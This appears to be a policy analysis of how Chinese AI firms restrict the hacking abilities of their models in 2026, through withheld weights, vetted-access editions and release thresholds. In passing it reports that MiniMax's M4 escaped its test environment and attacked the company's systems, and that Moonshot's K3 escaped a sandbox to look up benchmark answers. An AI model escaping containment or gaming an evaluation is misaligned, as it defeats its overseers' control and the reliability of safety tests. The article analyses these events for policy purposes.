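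The public version of MiniMax's M4 lacks some of the model's hacking ability. MiniMax reserves the full "Cyber edition" for approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's software directory page *MiniMax M4*. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that these institutions must be in China. MiniMax has given no date for a wider release of the Cyber edition. It has also delayed releasing M4's weights until it and outside evaluators finish their safety tests, which it hopes will take a few weeks.

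MiniMax justified the restrictions by citing what M4 did in tests and training. The model broke several modern encryption schemes that had no reported practical attack, and it found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape its test environment, gain control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company strengthened in response.

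In November MiniMax had described MIM, an even more restricted model for codebreaking. MIM solved 55 of the 94 open problems in a public challenge on the McEliece encryption method, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). It did not break the standards that protect most internet traffic. MiniMax offers neither weights nor a hosted service for MIM, but qualified researchers can ask for access by email. The company published the attack code, so cryptographers can confirm that the attacks work, but without the model they can't tell how much of the work it did by itself.

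M4 poses a similar problem. Anyone can pay to test the public version, but measuring what MiniMax removed requires the Cyber edition, which foreign government institutes presumably can't get. How hard the removal is to reverse depends on how MiniMax did it. If it trained the public version to refuse, users could easily undo this once they had the weights, as they did with GLM-5.3. If it kept the relevant exercises out of the training, as Moonshot did, restoring the ability would take much more work.

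The restrictions probably cost MiniMax little revenue. Few ordinary customers need the missing abilities, and until the weights come out, everyone who wants M4 has to buy access from MiniMax or its partners. The company does give up sales of the Cyber edition to foreign security firms, which might have paid well for it.

### Why they might hold back

At least five motives could explain these decisions, and they lead to different expectations about what the companies will do next.

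| Possible main motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Anthropic and OpenAI | Chinese companies copy later American changes, including any loosening |
| Chinese regulation | Restrictions follow the government's categories and apply mainly to foreigners |
| Pressure from Washington | Companies with the most to lose in America restrict the most |
| Commercial advantage | Companies withhold whatever they can sell, whether or not it concerns hacking |
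| Alarm at test results | Restrictions follow a bad result and apply at home as well as abroad |

*Imitation* would explain the form of MiniMax's restrictions. Like Anthropic with Fable and Mythos, the company sells the public a limited version of a model and gives vetted institutions a stronger one. 刘 discusses DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's 18 November account of its safety measures and a 30 November proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to limit how fast AI can help build better AI. DeepSeek can hardly have written its policy in the three days after that proposal, but it had seen American companies publish similar frameworks for years. It also had a Chinese example, a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which its red lines draw on.

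*Chinese regulation* fits the domestic limit on the Cyber edition best. Beijing's October proposal would restrict exports of AI hacking technology but not its use by Chinese institutions. Regulation fits Moonshot's decision less well. The company launched K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal, so it must have chosen the training material earlier to leave time for training and testing. Officials may have told companies beforehand what to expect, but only the companies' internal records could show this.

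The Chinese government seems comfortable with the new restrictions. Ma presents them as a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility and quotes Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing, who calls them stricter thresholds for the most advanced systems, not an abandonment of open source. Ma also criticises Anthropic's chief executive in the same article. A Chinese company can therefore hold back without appearing to follow an American one.

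*Pressure from Washington* has been considerable. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and sanctions remain possible. Weakening a model's hacking skill doesn't answer an accusation about chips, but it might make sanctions harder to justify. Z.ai's behaviour is some evidence against this explanation, because it was already on the US trade blacklist yet withheld the least of the three companies that released new models. But it may have felt that it had little left to lose in America.

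Commercial advantage explains the delays better than it explains the cuts in hacking ability. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* describes how MiniMax had already launched an earlier model, M2.7, without publishing its weights. Customers who had been running the company's models themselves then had to use its service or look elsewhere. M4 should also be cheap to host, which makes selling access more attractive. MiniMax calculates that the model processes three times as much on Huawei's chips as Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's most advanced ones. But a company that only wanted to sell access would withhold the weights, and would have no reason to make its own service worse at hacking.

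Publicity might be such a reason. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release in full also advertises how capable the model is, and it loses little if few customers want the part it withholds.

*Alarm* would explain why MiniMax and Moonshot singled out hacking. An AI company has an interest in preventing its model from attacking the company's own computers, whatever regulators or rivals do. Moonshot also had a warning in August, two months before it released K3.1 Pro, when K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. But everything outsiders know about M4's attacks comes from MiniMax, so alarm and advertising, as explanations, both depend on the company's own account.

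The motives were most likely mixed, with commercial interests behind the delays, regulation behind the preference for domestic institutions, and some real concern behind the cuts in hacking ability. Events in 2027 could help to distinguish them. If Beijing drops the hacking entries from its final rules and MiniMax still keeps the Cyber edition from foreigners, regulation was probably not the main reason. If Anthropic makes its filters more precise, as it has promised, and Chinese companies loosen theirs soon afterwards, they were probably imitating Anthropic. The most informative case would be a company that withholds a model its customers badly want after finding a dangerous ability in it.

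The motive also affects how long the restraint will last. Companies that copy American ones may stop holding back when the Americans do, and those that delay for profit will publish their weights once someone else's free model takes their customers. Companies that hold back because they fear their own models should become more afraid as the models improve.

### A limit that moves

Moonshot and DeepSeek both measure a new model against what is already available. Moonshot aimed not to exceed the strongest free model. If every developer managed this, the hacking skill available to everyone would stop rising. DeepSeek's rules let it exceed that level if its committee approves.

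Another company's careless release can weaken DeepSeek's rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest open-weight model scores 70 for hacking, the red line is at 80 and the best closed model scores 100. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 counts as L2, fails the red-line analysis and stays private. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 because it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. It no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though it is as dangerous as before.

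DeepSeek could reply that its release would add little risk because attackers would use the stronger model anyway. That may be wrong if DeepSeek's model is smaller or cheaper to run, since more people could then use it. DeepSeek's Flash models became popular with attackers partly because they cost little. Applying the red lines to L1 models as well would close this gap in the policy.

The strictest level may rarely apply. In 2026 open-weight models were usually several months behind closed ones at hacking, and a model that far behind is at most L2. A model as skilled as Mythos Preview would have been L3 in April, when only a few closed models were that good. By September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same model would have been L2, even if DeepSeek had done nothing to make it safer.

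The choice of test can change the level too. K3.1 Pro scored below V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test, which would make it L1. But on the UK institute's simulated networks it did something no open-weight model had done, which suggests L2. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by Z.ai's own figures, and would have been L3 on that test alone. DeepSeek leaves such conflicts to expert judgement, and its experts may be tempted to trust the test that permits a release.

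Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is difficult in practice because the filters on public closed models block many hacking requests. If DeepSeek's testers counted those refusals as failures, the closed models would look weak and DeepSeek's would reach L3 sooner than they should. Using published scores would avoid this problem, but companies usually choose which tests to report.

A fixed limit would stay the same whatever other companies released. A developer could decide, for example, not to publish any model that reliably writes working browser exploits. The developer would lose more business under such a rule, since customers could get a model with that skill from a rival, and the rule would become pointless for that skill once enough rivals had published such models. But it would stop each release from making the next one easier to approve.

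### Those who publish as before

Restraint has spread unevenly. Besides MiniMax and DeepSeek, Ma lists Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as companies that have reportedly announced new restrictions on misuse, but gives no details. The list does not include Xiaomi, whose MiMo V2.6 Pro refused almost nothing in CyberDualEval.

Companies that restrict their largest models may keep publishing smaller ones. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's announcement, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, about an eightieth of M4's size. A model like that is probably far from the frontier, so even DeepSeek's rules would allow its release with a standard assessment. It is also small enough for many more people to run privately.

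The new rules don't apply to models that are already public. In early December an attacker could still download GLM-5.3, which can build browser exploits, or V4.1-Flash, which beat the trimmed Kimi on Moonshot's test.
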